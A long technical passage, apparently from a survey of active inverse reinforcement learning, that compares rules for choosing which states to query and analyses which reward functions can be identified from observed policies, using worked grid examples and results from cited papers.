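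Nowak's results show that the number of queries needed depends heavily on which queries are available. If the hypotheses are half-spaces in any number of dimensions and the observer can query any point in the space, generalised binary search identifies one of a million hypotheses with at most 35 queries, where the minimum is 20. A similar result would hold for reward weights if the observer could choose any difference in feature counts. If the available queries are restricted, the observer may do no better than checking the hypotheses one at a time.

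For example, suppose there are eight kinds of box, whose unknown values (the weights) are non-negative and sum to 1. Each of eight states offers a choice between one kind of box and a package containing half a box of every kind, which is worth 0.5 whatever the weights are. The policy takes the single box only if its value is at least 0.5. At the centroid each kind is worth 0.125, so all eight boundaries are far from it. Each state where the policy takes the package rules out only 1/128 of the original volume of possible weights, so 94% remains if it does so in all eight.

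Suppose the observer knows that one of eight kinds of box holds nearly all the value, but not which one. Each query tests a single kind, so the observer may need seven queries, although three yes-or-no answers can distinguish eight possibilities. Nowak gives an equivalent example, in which each hypothesis assigns +1 to a different interval, and notes that no method can beat checking the hypotheses one by one. A state that offered four kinds of box against the other four would halve the possibilities. To obtain such a state, the observer would have to alter the environment, as Villin and colleagues do.

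The guarantee can also fail because the remaining weights need not form a convex set. In the earlier example with two later outcomes, answer a removes only the range from 0.4 to 0.6, a fifth of the interval. That is less than Grünbaum's theorem guarantees for a cut through the centroid, because the answer removes the middle of the interval instead of cutting off one side.

Once the set is in pieces, even a clean cut through the centroid may remove little of it. Suppose the remaining values of a weight run from 0 to 0.01 and from 0.99 to 0.9901. Their average is about 0.015, which lies in the gap, and a cut there could remove only 1% of the set.

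The query loop doesn't need convexity, since it only counts samples. Nowak cites several proofs that, even without the conditions on coherence or neighbours, choosing the most even split requires at most about log N times as many queries as the best possible strategy. This guarantee is fairly weak, since the factor is about 6 for 500 hypotheses. It also only compares the loop with the best strategy the environment allows, so when that strategy is slow, as it is with the eight boxes, the loop will be slow too.

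## How should states be chosen when actions are noisy and some reward errors do no harm?

The query loop discards a weight vector as soon as the policy takes an action that is not optimal under it, so a single mistake by the policy can permanently eliminate the true weights. An observer who expects mistakes can instead keep every weight vector and lower the probability of those that don't fit the policy's action, as Melo and Lopes do.

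When actions are noisy, no candidate reward's probability falls to zero, so the observer always has some uncertainty left and must decide which uncertainties are worth a query. Many are not, because a policy planned with slightly wrong reward weights is often just as good as one planned with the right weights.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in 2007 as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The observer starts with a prior P(w), which gives the probability of each weight vector before any queries. After the policy takes actions a₁, a₂, … at states s₁, s₂, …, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

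P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(a₁ | s₁, w) × P(a₂ | s₂, w) × …

The usual model of a noisy policy is the softmax,

P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ_w(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ_w(s, b)),

where Q_w is the optimal Q-value under w and the sum runs over all actions b. The number β measures how reliably the policy chooses well. At β = 0 it acts at random. Otherwise, an action worth 1 less than another is e^β times less likely, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

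The denominator depends on w, so the observer has to calculate it for every candidate w. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum write the denominators for several answers as a single constant. An observer who really treated them as constant would favour weights that make every action valuable.

Suppose the observer of the six-cell grid with the shaded cell considers the weights (−1, −4) and (−1, −2) equally likely. At the top right, (−1, −4) gives Q-values of −4.10 for down, −4.69 for up and right, and −5.41 for left, while (−1, −2) gives −3.61 for left, −4.10 for down, and −4.25 for up and right. If β is 2, the policy moves left 4.3% of the time under (−1, −4) and 51.6% of the time under (−1, −2).

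If the policy moves left, the probability of (−1, −4) falls from 50% to 7.6%. If it then moves down in three more queries at the same cell, the probability rises to 70%. The query loop would have discarded (−1, −4) after the first answer and (−1, −2) after the second, leaving no candidates. Repeating a query helps here, though it would be pointless if the policy always took the same action at a given cell. If the true weights are (−1, −4), the observer needs an average of about eight queries at the top right to become 99% sure of them.

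The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the observer usually draws samples from it with a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights. Each step requires solving the decision process again. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues report that sampling took between five seconds and five minutes per query, and that scoring the candidate states added almost no time. They also tried variational inference, a faster approximation, but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries.

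### How the hard constraints return

The table shows how one answer of "left" at the top right affects the probability of (−1, −4) as the noise decreases.

| β | Chance of "left" under (−1, −4) | Chance of "left" under (−1, −2) | Probability of (−1, −4) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 85.4% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 98.9% | 0.0002% |

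As β grows without limit, the softmax divides all the probability evenly among the best actions. If k actions tie for best under w, an answer multiplies the probability of w by 1/k if it is one of those actions and by zero otherwise. The factor of 1/k makes weights that produce ties less probable but doesn't exclude them. The weights that still have nonzero probability are the ones the query loop would keep. Once the observer has an answer from every state, these weights form the consistent reward set, which is a cone, or a polytope if the weights are bounded.

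With a finite β, an action's probability changes gradually across the edge of each half-space. An agent whose weights lie on the line w₁ = 2.539w₀ is equally likely to move left or down from the top right. If w₀ = −1, moving down becomes ten times as likely as moving left at w₁ = −3.82 when β = 2, and at w₁ = −2.67 when β = 20.

The slope can also distinguish between weights that satisfy the same hard constraints. An optimal policy avoids the shaded cell whether its weight is −4 or −8, so its answers set no lower limit on that weight. A softmax policy with β = 2 enters the cell from the top right 4.3% of the time if the weight is −4, but only about once in 30,000 times if it is −8. Bajgar and colleagues remark that assuming a perfectly optimal expert makes the reward harder to identify. However, the extra information depends on the softmax model being accurate and the observer knowing β.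 Doubling β has the same effect on the answers as doubling all the weights, so the observer cannot tell the two apart from the answers alone.

### Information about the reward

An observer who wants to know the weights themselves can choose the query that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about them the most. The expected information gain of a query at s is

EIG(s) = E[log P(a | s, w) − log P(a | s)],

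where the average is over weights w from the posterior and over the actions a that a policy with those weights would take. P(a | s) is the average of P(a | s, w) over the posterior. The result equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the observer knew the weights. The subtraction removes the policy's own randomness. In a jail cell where every action is equally good, the two entropies are equal and the gain is zero, so this rule does not get stuck there as the action-entropy rule does.

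In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar and colleagues apply the formula to whole trajectories. For each starting state, the observer draws sample rewards from the posterior, simulates trajectories under each one, and compares a trajectory's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. The transition probabilities cancel in this comparison. The resulting estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the number of sampled rewards, so an observer with too few samples will underrate long and informative trajectories.

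Simulating equally often from every state wastes simulations on unpromising ones. Bajgar and colleagues therefore treat each simulated trajectory as a noisy measurement of its starting state's information gain. They keep a running mean and standard deviation for every state, and simulate next from the state where the mean plus three standard deviations is highest. Simulating equally often from every state needed about twice as many simulations to do as well.

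Cui and Niekum use information gain for a different kind of query. The robot proposes a trajectory, and a person divides it into good and bad segments. A "good" label on an action has the softmax probability of that action, and a "bad" label has the remaining probability. The score for one action is

P(good) × D(good) + P(bad) × D(bad),

where D measures how far the label would shift the posterior (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The score for a trajectory adds these up, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before, because the later scores rest on guesses about the earlier labels. To keep the trajectories easy to judge, Cui and Niekum generate each one from the optimal policy for a single sampled reward.

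The label model mishandles ties. If two actions tie for best, each has a softmax probability of at most one half, so the model predicts that a person will label each of them bad at least half the time, even with no noise.

Cui and Niekum tested the method with simulated users on 8×8 grids. With 48 features and eight-step trajectories, the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues learned faster per round, as expected, since it received eight optimal actions each time. But Cui and Niekum's method required users to mark only two or three segments per trajectory, and it did better for the same labelling effort. When 40% of the labels were wrong, assuming a lower β improved the results.

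### Information that changes no decision

Suppose β is 1 and the observer can query two unrelated states, X and Y, each with two actions. At X, one action is worth 0 and the other is worth either −0.5 or −2, with equal probability. At Y, one action is worth 0.4 more than the other, but the observer doesn't know which action is better.

At X, the policy takes the worse action 38% of the time if that action is worth −0.5 and 12% of the time if it is worth −2. A query there gives 0.067 bits of information about the reward on average. At Y, the policy takes the better action only 60% of the time, so a query gives 0.028 bits. A rule that maximises information about the reward will therefore select X. But the observer already knows the right action at X, so only a query at Y could improve its decisions.

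The same thing can happen in the six-cell grid. An observer that knows w₀ is −1 and w₁ is either −4 or −8 already knows the best action in every cell. It can still learn about w₁ by repeatedly querying the top-right cell to see how often the policy mistakenly moves left. This is worth doing if the observer wants to know the reward itself or use it in a different environment, but not if it only wants to act well in this one.

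Uncertainty and performance can be only loosely connected, as in a 5×5 grid example from Cui and Niekum. Their second query reduced the posterior entropy from 232 to 160, but the policy loss only from 32% to 28%. Their fourth query barely changed the entropy, from 151.7 to 150.4, but eliminated the remaining 24% loss.

### Expected myopic gain

Cohn and colleagues score a query by how much its answer would improve the observer's own plan. Let π be the best plan before the query and π′ the best plan after the policy answers a at s. The expected myopic gain is

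EMG(s) = Σ P(a | s) × (V(π′) − V(π)),

where the sum runs over possible answers a. Both values start from the observer's current state and are averages over the posterior that includes the answer. Value is linear in the reward, so a plan's average value over all possible rewards equals its value under the average reward. The observer therefore has to plan only once for each possible answer. In the example with X and Y, the gain is zero at X and 0.04 at Y.

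The score is myopic because it ignores later queries. Suppose that the observer is 90% sure that action a is better than action b, and that the policy takes the better action 80% of the time. If the policy answers b, the observer's confidence in a falls to 69%, so the observer will still choose a. No single answer can change the plan, so the expected myopic gain is zero. Two answers of b would lower the confidence to 36% and change the choice, but an observer that relies on this score alone has no reason to make the first query. Information gain avoids this problem because it counts any answer that shifts the probabilities.

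Cohn and colleagues compared their rule, expected myopic gain, with the entropy rule in Puddle World, a 21×21 grid in which two unknown locations each give off positive or negative reward. With a discount factor of 0.2, expected myopic gain was clearly better over five queries, and the entropy rule was no better than random. At that discount factor, little matters beyond the area near the starting cell, and the entropy rule does not account for where the agent starts. With a discount factor of 0.99, the entropy rule was ahead by the fourth query. At 0.999, expected myopic gain was better again, because its queries focused on finding the best place for the agent to stay and not on the small penalty for crossing a puddle to get there.

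The disadvantage of expected myopic gain is its computing time. In a driving simulation with 1,000 candidate rewards, scoring a state this way took about 200 times as long as scoring it by entropy. For choosing a single query, entropy did better when computing time was limited to less than about three seconds, and expected myopic gain did better when more time was allowed. A hybrid that shortlisted states by entropy and chose among them by expected myopic gain did at least as well as either rule at every time limit.

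### Value at risk

An average can hide a small chance of a large loss. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore query the state where the observer's current policy π has the highest value at risk. This is a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the loss

V*_w(s) − V^π_w(s)

over the posterior. To estimate it, the observer calculates the loss for each sampled w, sorts the results and reads off the percentile. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the sorted losses to place an upper confidence bound on the percentile as well. With 100 independent samples, for instance, the second-largest loss is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 96% probability. The random walk produces correlated samples, so in practice the observer needs more of them.

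The observer can also use the bound to decide when to stop, which it can do once the value at risk is low enough everywhere. But a percentile doesn't measure the losses above it. If a policy has a 4% chance of a disastrous loss and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk at the 95th percentile is zero.

The rule can also query the start of a path when a later choice matters more, as in an example from Bajgar and colleagues. At the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives 10 and the other −10. The observer doesn't know which action is which at either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, wrong choices at both states lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 when starting from the first state, compared with 20 for a wrong choice when starting from the second. Each loss is likely enough to set the 95th percentile for its starting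 state, so the rule queries the first state.

If the policy acts without error, that query lowers the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.5 to 9.5. A query at the second state would have lowered it to 1. (Bajgar and colleagues' example gives average losses as values at risk, though they are half as large as the percentiles, and its formula for the initial loss has 10γ where it should have 5γ. Neither error affects the conclusion.) The poor first choice does limited damage here because the rule would select the second state next. On a longer path, it might take many queries to reach the choice that matters.

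In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2024), Zayanov, Melo and Lopes adapt the rule for a teacher who has to infer what a student currently wants. The original rule assumes that answers come from one fixed policy, but the student's policy changes after every lesson. They therefore start from the previous estimate of the student's weights and update it using only the latest trajectory.

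### Information about regret

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* combines the two approaches by measuring information about the observer's mistakes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with an optimal policy. A policy meets the (ε, δ) condition if its regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

To avoid the problem with paths, Bajgar and colleagues use immediate regret, which blames each state only for the choice made there:

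R(s, a) = max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}.

R(s, a) is how much better it would be to take a than the observer's current choice, π(s), if optimal actions followed in both cases. For every state and action, the observer gives π(s) one of three labels. It is "correct" relative to a if R(s, a) = 0, "approximately correct" if R(s, a) is positive but below (1 − γ)ε, and "not correct" otherwise. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because a loss of (1 − γ)ε at every step adds up to ε over an infinite future.

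The method, PAC-EIG, selects the query with the highest expected information gain about the full set of labels, E:

PAC-EIG(s) = I(τ; E | s, answers so far),

where I is mutual information and τ is the trajectory that the policy would produce from s. A single-state query is a trajectory of length one.

Measuring information about total regret would not be enough. Suppose one action is certain to return 0, while the other two return 50 and −100, but the observer doesn't know which is which. An observer that maximises expected return picks the safe action, so its regret is certain to be 50. From a query it would learn which action returns 50, but nothing new about the size of its regret. The separate labels for each action make this query valuable.

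To approximate the score, the observer draws M samples of the Q-values from the posterior and works out the labels for each. It then simulates a trajectory from each sample and calculates

(1/M) Σ [log p(τᵢ | Eᵢ, s) − log p(τᵢ | s)].

To estimate p(τᵢ | Eᵢ, s), it averages the softmax probabilities over all samples with the same labels as sample i. With 100 states and five actions, 400 labels can vary, so even among a few hundred samples, two will rarely match on all of them. When no other sample matches, the average covers only sample i, and the score measures information about the Q-values in general. The journal version of the paper suggests using only the labels of states near the trajectory to save computation. This would also make matches more common.

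#### The guarantee

The proof shows that the observer always has something to learn until it meets the PAC condition. If no policy meets it, then in at least one state the observer's action falls short by (1 − γ)ε or more with probability at least δ/|S|. The observer always picks the action that is most likely to be optimal, so that action also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being correct. A softmax policy behaves differently in the two cases. Querying that state therefore gives an expected information gain of at least

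δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

Together, the labels for all the policies the observer might adopt contain at most ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1) nats of information. Dividing this by the minimum information gain per query gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries.

For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion queries. The journal version has a different formula, which gives about 360 billion. In the experiments, a variant of the method met the condition after 50 queries. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that the method cannot get stuck on an uninformative state.

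The result requires finite sets of states and actions, known transitions, and a softmax policy whose β the observer knows. It also assumes that the observer has a sound prior and can calculate the posterior exactly. If the real policy makes systematic errors that the softmax does not describe, the observer may meet the condition according to its own posterior and still be wrong.

The method does not fully ignore harmless errors. In the two-state example, raising ε only changes the label for a mistake at the first state from "not correct" to "approximately correct". A query there would still settle whether the observer's action is correct, which would give almost as much information as a query at the second state, where a mistake causes large regret. Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless say that a large enough ε would make the method select the second state. With just two labels, for acceptable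 and unacceptable regret, small errors would no longer count, but the proof needs the middle label to separate the cases in which the policy behaves differently.

### What the comparisons show

In Brown and Niekum's 2019 benchmark, which used error-free answers on 100 random 10×10 grids, the entropy rule ended up no better than random. Cui and Niekum's information gain and the value-at-risk rule both did better in later queries. Value at risk came close to SCOT, which has access to the true policy. SCOT is greedy, though, so the number of queries it uses isn't a strict lower limit.

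In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues ran experiments with noisy answers, repeating each test on 16 random instances. In a 6×6 grid with three unknown kinds of terrain and a jail cell, observers that maximised information about the reward or about regret always found an optimal policy within ten trajectories.

The differences were larger on 10×10 grids where every cell had its own random reward and the agent could start in only two cells. Using single-state queries, a weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero regret by the 50th query and met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1. This version multiplies the regret in each state by how often the observer's policy is expected to visit it. Value at risk and information about the reward learned about equally much about the reward, but both had higher regret. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as these two, so the advantage seems to come from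 ignoring cells that the agent rarely visits. (The journal version attributes the 50-query result to PAC-EIG without mentioning any weighting.)

The published guarantee does not cover the weighted version. Bajgar and colleagues keep the threshold for each state at (1 − γ)ε, but in a grid of 100 cells, weighted regrets just below that threshold could add up to almost 10ε. An observer would need a stricter threshold to get the same guarantee.

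On 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere and the answers were noisier (β = 2), choosing states by value at risk, by information about the reward, or by information about regret worked about equally well, and the other rules did worse. Value at risk remains a strong choice despite its weakness on paths, and a specialised rule seems to help most when much of the environment is irrelevant to the task. All these comparisons used simulated policies that either acted optimally or followed the softmax exactly, so they are weak evidence about human experts.

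Work from 2026 helps to explain why learning about the reward is often enough. Villin and colleagues consider an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which also leads to a softmax policy. If the estimated weights differ from the true ones by a small vector u, the loss in value is approximately

½ uᵀHu,

where H is a matrix that depends on the environment and the true weights. The same matrix measures how much demonstrations in that environment reveal about the weights in each direction. Errors that cost a lot are therefore the easiest to detect, and errors that cost nothing are undetectable. Once their method has a reasonable first estimate, its guaranteed loss falls roughly in proportion to the number of trajectories, so halving the loss takes about twice as many. In the bound for PAC-EIG, halving a small ε takes about four times as many queries, although the two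 results measure loss differently.

This match between the harm an error does and the evidence for it holds only within one environment. An error along a direction where H is zero may change the best policy in another environment, and no number of demonstrations from the original environment will reveal it.

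## What can never be identified by querying states in one environment?

Once an observer has queried every state, it knows the policy and can learn nothing more about an optimal one from further queries in that environment. Two sets of reward weights that lead to the same policy produce the same answer to every query, so the observer cannot tell them apart, whichever states it queries.

### Finitely many policies

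If there are |S| states and |A| actions, there are at most |A|^|S| policies that always take the same action in a given state. If the policy breaks ties by a fixed rule, each weight vector leads to exactly one of these policies. The infinitely many weight vectors therefore fall into finitely many groups, where all the vectors in a group lead to the same policy. Queries can show which group contains the true weights, but they can't distinguish between vectors in the same group.

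In the six-cell grid with the shaded cell, the agent has a choice in five cells, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. Suppose the observer knows that white cells have weight −1 and that the shaded weight is between −10 and 0. The optimal policy changes only when the shaded weight crosses −0.1, −1 or −2.539, so these values divide its range into four intervals. If the policy takes the detour, the shaded weight is between −10 and −2.539. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, −6.27, which may be off by 3.73 however many queries the observer makes.

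Larger environments can have smaller groups, but any finite environment limits the precision of the estimate. With N policies, the observer can reach at most N different estimates. If there are d weights, each between −1 and 1, then for some true weights at least one entry of the estimate is off by N^(−1/d) or more. Keeping every error below 0.01 with eight weights would require more than 10¹⁶ policies. A grid of 27 cells has that many, though most of them may not be optimal for any weights.

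### Changes of reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q-value by c, so the same actions remain the best.

Adding a constant k to every reward doesn't change which actions are best if the process never ends, because every trajectory gains the same amount, k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ). If the process can end, a trajectory that visits n cells gains k(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on its length. In the grid with the shaded cell, weights of −1 and −4 make the policy take the detour from the top right. Subtracting 2 from both weights lowers the return of the five-cell detour by 8.19 and that of the three-cell shortcut by only 5.42, so the shortcut becomes better. Adding 2 makes white cells worth 1 each, and the agent stays on them forever. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, therefore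 treats constants as harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a more general change, potential-based shaping, in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms are

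(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each potential the agent receives cancels the one it pays a step later. Every Q-value at s therefore falls by Φ(s), whatever the action, and the agent's choices stay the same.

If the process ends after T moves, the sum also contains γ^T Φ(s_T), which does not cancel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the potential to be zero at terminal states. Adding a nonzero constant k to the reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. This potential is not zero at terminal states, so adding a constant can change behaviour in environments that have them.

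Scaling and shaping do not cover everything that an optimal policy leaves open. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of changes for an observer who sees every optimal action. Choose any value Ψ(s) for each state. Then set the rewards so that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for all others. The numbers Ψ(s) become the new optimal values, and the inequality leaves the rewards for rejected actions free to fall as low as one likes.

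In an extreme case, a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action can explain any policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a version in which the positive reward may differ between states, but it can fail. If the policy earns 1 per step by staying in one state and would earn 100 per step in the next, moving there is worthwhile even though the move itself earns nothing.

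### What known features rule out

If the reward depends only on the current cell, fewer potentials Φ can be used for shaping. The added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must be the same whichever cell comes next, so all the cells the agent can reach in one move from the same cell must have equal potentials.

In the grid with the mud, every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, so the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard. A, C and E must therefore share one potential, and B, D and F another. If each cell had its own weight, the observer could never determine these two numbers. For example, adding 0.9 to the rewards of A and E and subtracting 1 from those of B, D and F would change no choice. On the route from A through D, E and F to the goal, the changes cancel in pairs after discounting.

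Terrain weights rule this change out, because A, D, E and F are all plain ground and must have the same reward. The only change still possible is to add k to the weights for plain ground and mud and 10k to the weight for the goal. This adds 10k to the return of every trajectory, whether or not it reaches the goal. With k = −4, the weights (−1, −2, 10) become (−5, −6, −30), and the two routes from A are each worth 40 less than before. The agent still heads for the goal, because receiving −30 once is better than receiving −5 at every step forever. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent likes the goal or only wants to escape everything else.

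In the grid with the shaded cell, the goal is an ordinary white cell, so its reward cannot change by 10k while the rewards of the other white cells change by k. This freedom disappears too. Only the overall scale of the reward and the slack in the inequalities remain uncertain there.

The observer can look for hidden combinations of features before making any queries. It takes any policy π, calculates the feature counts, and looks for a non-zero vector v with

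v·(Φ_π(s, a) − Φ_π(s, b)) = 0 for every state s and every pair of actions a and b.

If v passes this test under one policy, it passes under all of them, because no single action changes the v-weighted total. Adding any multiple of v to the weights then leaves every choice unchanged. In the grid with the mud, v = (1, 1, 10) passes because the total is 10 after every action. The simplest case is a pair of features that always occur together, such as mud and dark ground on a map where all the mud is dark and nothing else is. Here v is 1 for one feature and −1 for the other, so the observer can learn only the sum of their weights.

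### Equations from a softmax policy

A softmax policy can reveal far more, provided the observer can read its action probabilities and knows its temperature λ, which is 1/β in the earlier notation. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the observer divides one probability by another:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)).

If the policy takes a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, then a is worth 1.386λ more than b. An optimal policy would show only that a is worth at least as much as b.

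In the grid with the shaded cell, one cell can be enough. With weights of −1 and −4 and λ = 0.5, the policy at the top right moves down 59.3% of the time, up 18.2%, right 18.2% and left 4.3%. Suppose the observer knows that the best continuation is the detour. Moving up hits the wall and delays the detour by a step, so comparing "down" with "up" gives

−0.590w₀ = 0.590,

and w₀ is −1. Comparing "down" with "left" gives

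2.285w₀ − 0.9w₁ = 1.315,

and w₁ is −4. If the observer doesn't know the temperature, the overall scale of the weights stays open.

The softmax still leaves the ambiguity from shaping, because shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. For example, the weights (−1, −2, 10) and (−5, −6, −30) give the same action probabilities in every cell of the grid with the mud.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much remains hidden when every state and action can have its own reward. Their softmax agent maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its actions. If v(s) is the best total it can achieve from s, including the entropy bonus, then

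λ log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s).

Rearranging gives the reward:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The policy determines the first term but does not determine v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of v, this formula gives a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. There are |S||A| unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one free number per state, which matches the free choice of v. Skalse and colleagues find the same ambiguity for softmax policies based on ordinary Q-values.

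Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward of λ log π(a | s). This reward depends only on the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and increases with it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out, for λ = 1, that this reward explains the policy perfectly.

To choose among these rewards, the observer must make an assumption that querying the policy cannot confirm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out one such assumption from econometrics and another from machine learning. Econometricians commonly treat the reward for one action as known in every state. The formula for that action then gives one equation per state, and together these equations determine v. If the assumption is false, the resulting reward still reproduces the policy but may predict the wrong behaviour when the environment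 changes.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also rules out many candidate rewards. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if both can directly follow the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. With deterministic transitions, one softmax policy then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The grid with the mud fails this condition for two reasons. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, squares of different colours are not linked, and the state that follows the end of the process is not linked to any square.

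### Tasks with a fixed number of steps

A known deadline can let the observer identify a potential that it otherwise could not. When every trajectory stops after T steps, shaping leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the return. If trajectories can end in states with different potentials, this term makes the agent prefer some of those states, and the observer can see that preference in its behaviour. The agent's policy also depends on how many steps remain, so the observer has to query the same state at different times.

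In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study such tasks with deterministic transitions and an entropy bonus. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the probability of a trajectory from a given start is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer can therefore work out the difference in total reward between two trajectories from the same start, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means the observer can also work out the reward of each state-action pair, up to a constant.

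An example from Cao and colleagues shows how the second step works. The agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Suppose each state has one reward, written as the state's letter, and a trajectory visits seven states, starting at A. Then ACBACBA is worth 3A + 2B + 2C, ABACBAB is worth 3A + 3B + C, and ABABABA is worth 4A + 3B. Subtracting the first total from the other two gives B − C and A + B − 2C, which determine every difference between the three rewards.

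If every move on a chessboard changes the colour of the agent's square, all trajectories of the same length from the same start visit the same number of black squares and the same number of white squares. Raising the reward equally on all black squares and lowering it equally on all white ones then changes the total reward of each of these trajectories by the same amount, so querying the policy cannot reveal the change.

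Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of regularity is the only obstacle when the agent can get from any state and action to any other. The reward is then strongly identifiable for a long enough deadline if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. One state where the agent can stay put is enough, because staying put is a cycle of length 1. They therefore advise a neuroscientist to let a mouse stand still in a maze when inferring what it values.

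The result depends on the agent controlling where it goes. In the counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. An agent that gets 10 extra reward in one state and an agent that gets the same reward in every state both choose their actions at random, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions, provided the actions are varied enough and the observer knows the reward for the final state. Both papers' results require the reward for a state and action to be the same at every step. If the reward may change with time, a deadline no longer removes the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for general state and action spaces, that in this case the observer can identify the reward only up to shaping and changes that the policy has zero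 probability of encountering.

### Two discount factors or two environments

Observing a second policy with the same reward but a different discount factor can also separate immediate rewards from future ones. In the grid with the mud, a softmax policy with a discount factor of 0.9 stays the same if we add k to the weights for plain ground and mud and 10k to the weight for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.8, the policy stays the same if we add 5k to the goal's weight instead of 10k. Only k = 0 leaves both policies unchanged, so together they determine all three weights.

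Cao and colleagues prove a general version. They write the reward in terms of each policy and its unknown values, then set the two expressions equal:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

Each state and action gives one equation, and only 2|S| values are unknown. If the discount factors or transitions differ in the right way, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. The observer can't determine that constant without already knowing at least one reward, such as a reward of zero after the process ends.

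*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ form a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent equations. The test uses only the transitions and discount factors, so the observer can run it before seeing either policy. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. A 100-cell grid also passed, both with two levels of random movement and with two discount factors.

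Small errors in the estimated transitions can change the rank, so an observer who relies on estimates needs a margin for error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fit the policies may exclude the true reward. With many experts, however, only a few sets of discount factors fit the policies, so the observer can learn something about the discount factors too.

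Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes over time without influence from the agent or the other variables. An agent that hates rain and one that doesn't care about it may behave identically, because neither can affect the rain.

Known features can help even when the environments alone don't identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 400 states, and identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but two environments gave only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments determined the weights exactly.

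### Ambiguity that changes no decision

Skalse and colleagues give a test of whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use of the reward. They write f(R) for the data a reward R would produce and g(R) for the result the observer wants to compute from R. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Nearly all the data sources they consider are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the observer made its queries, even though most leave the reward ambiguous.

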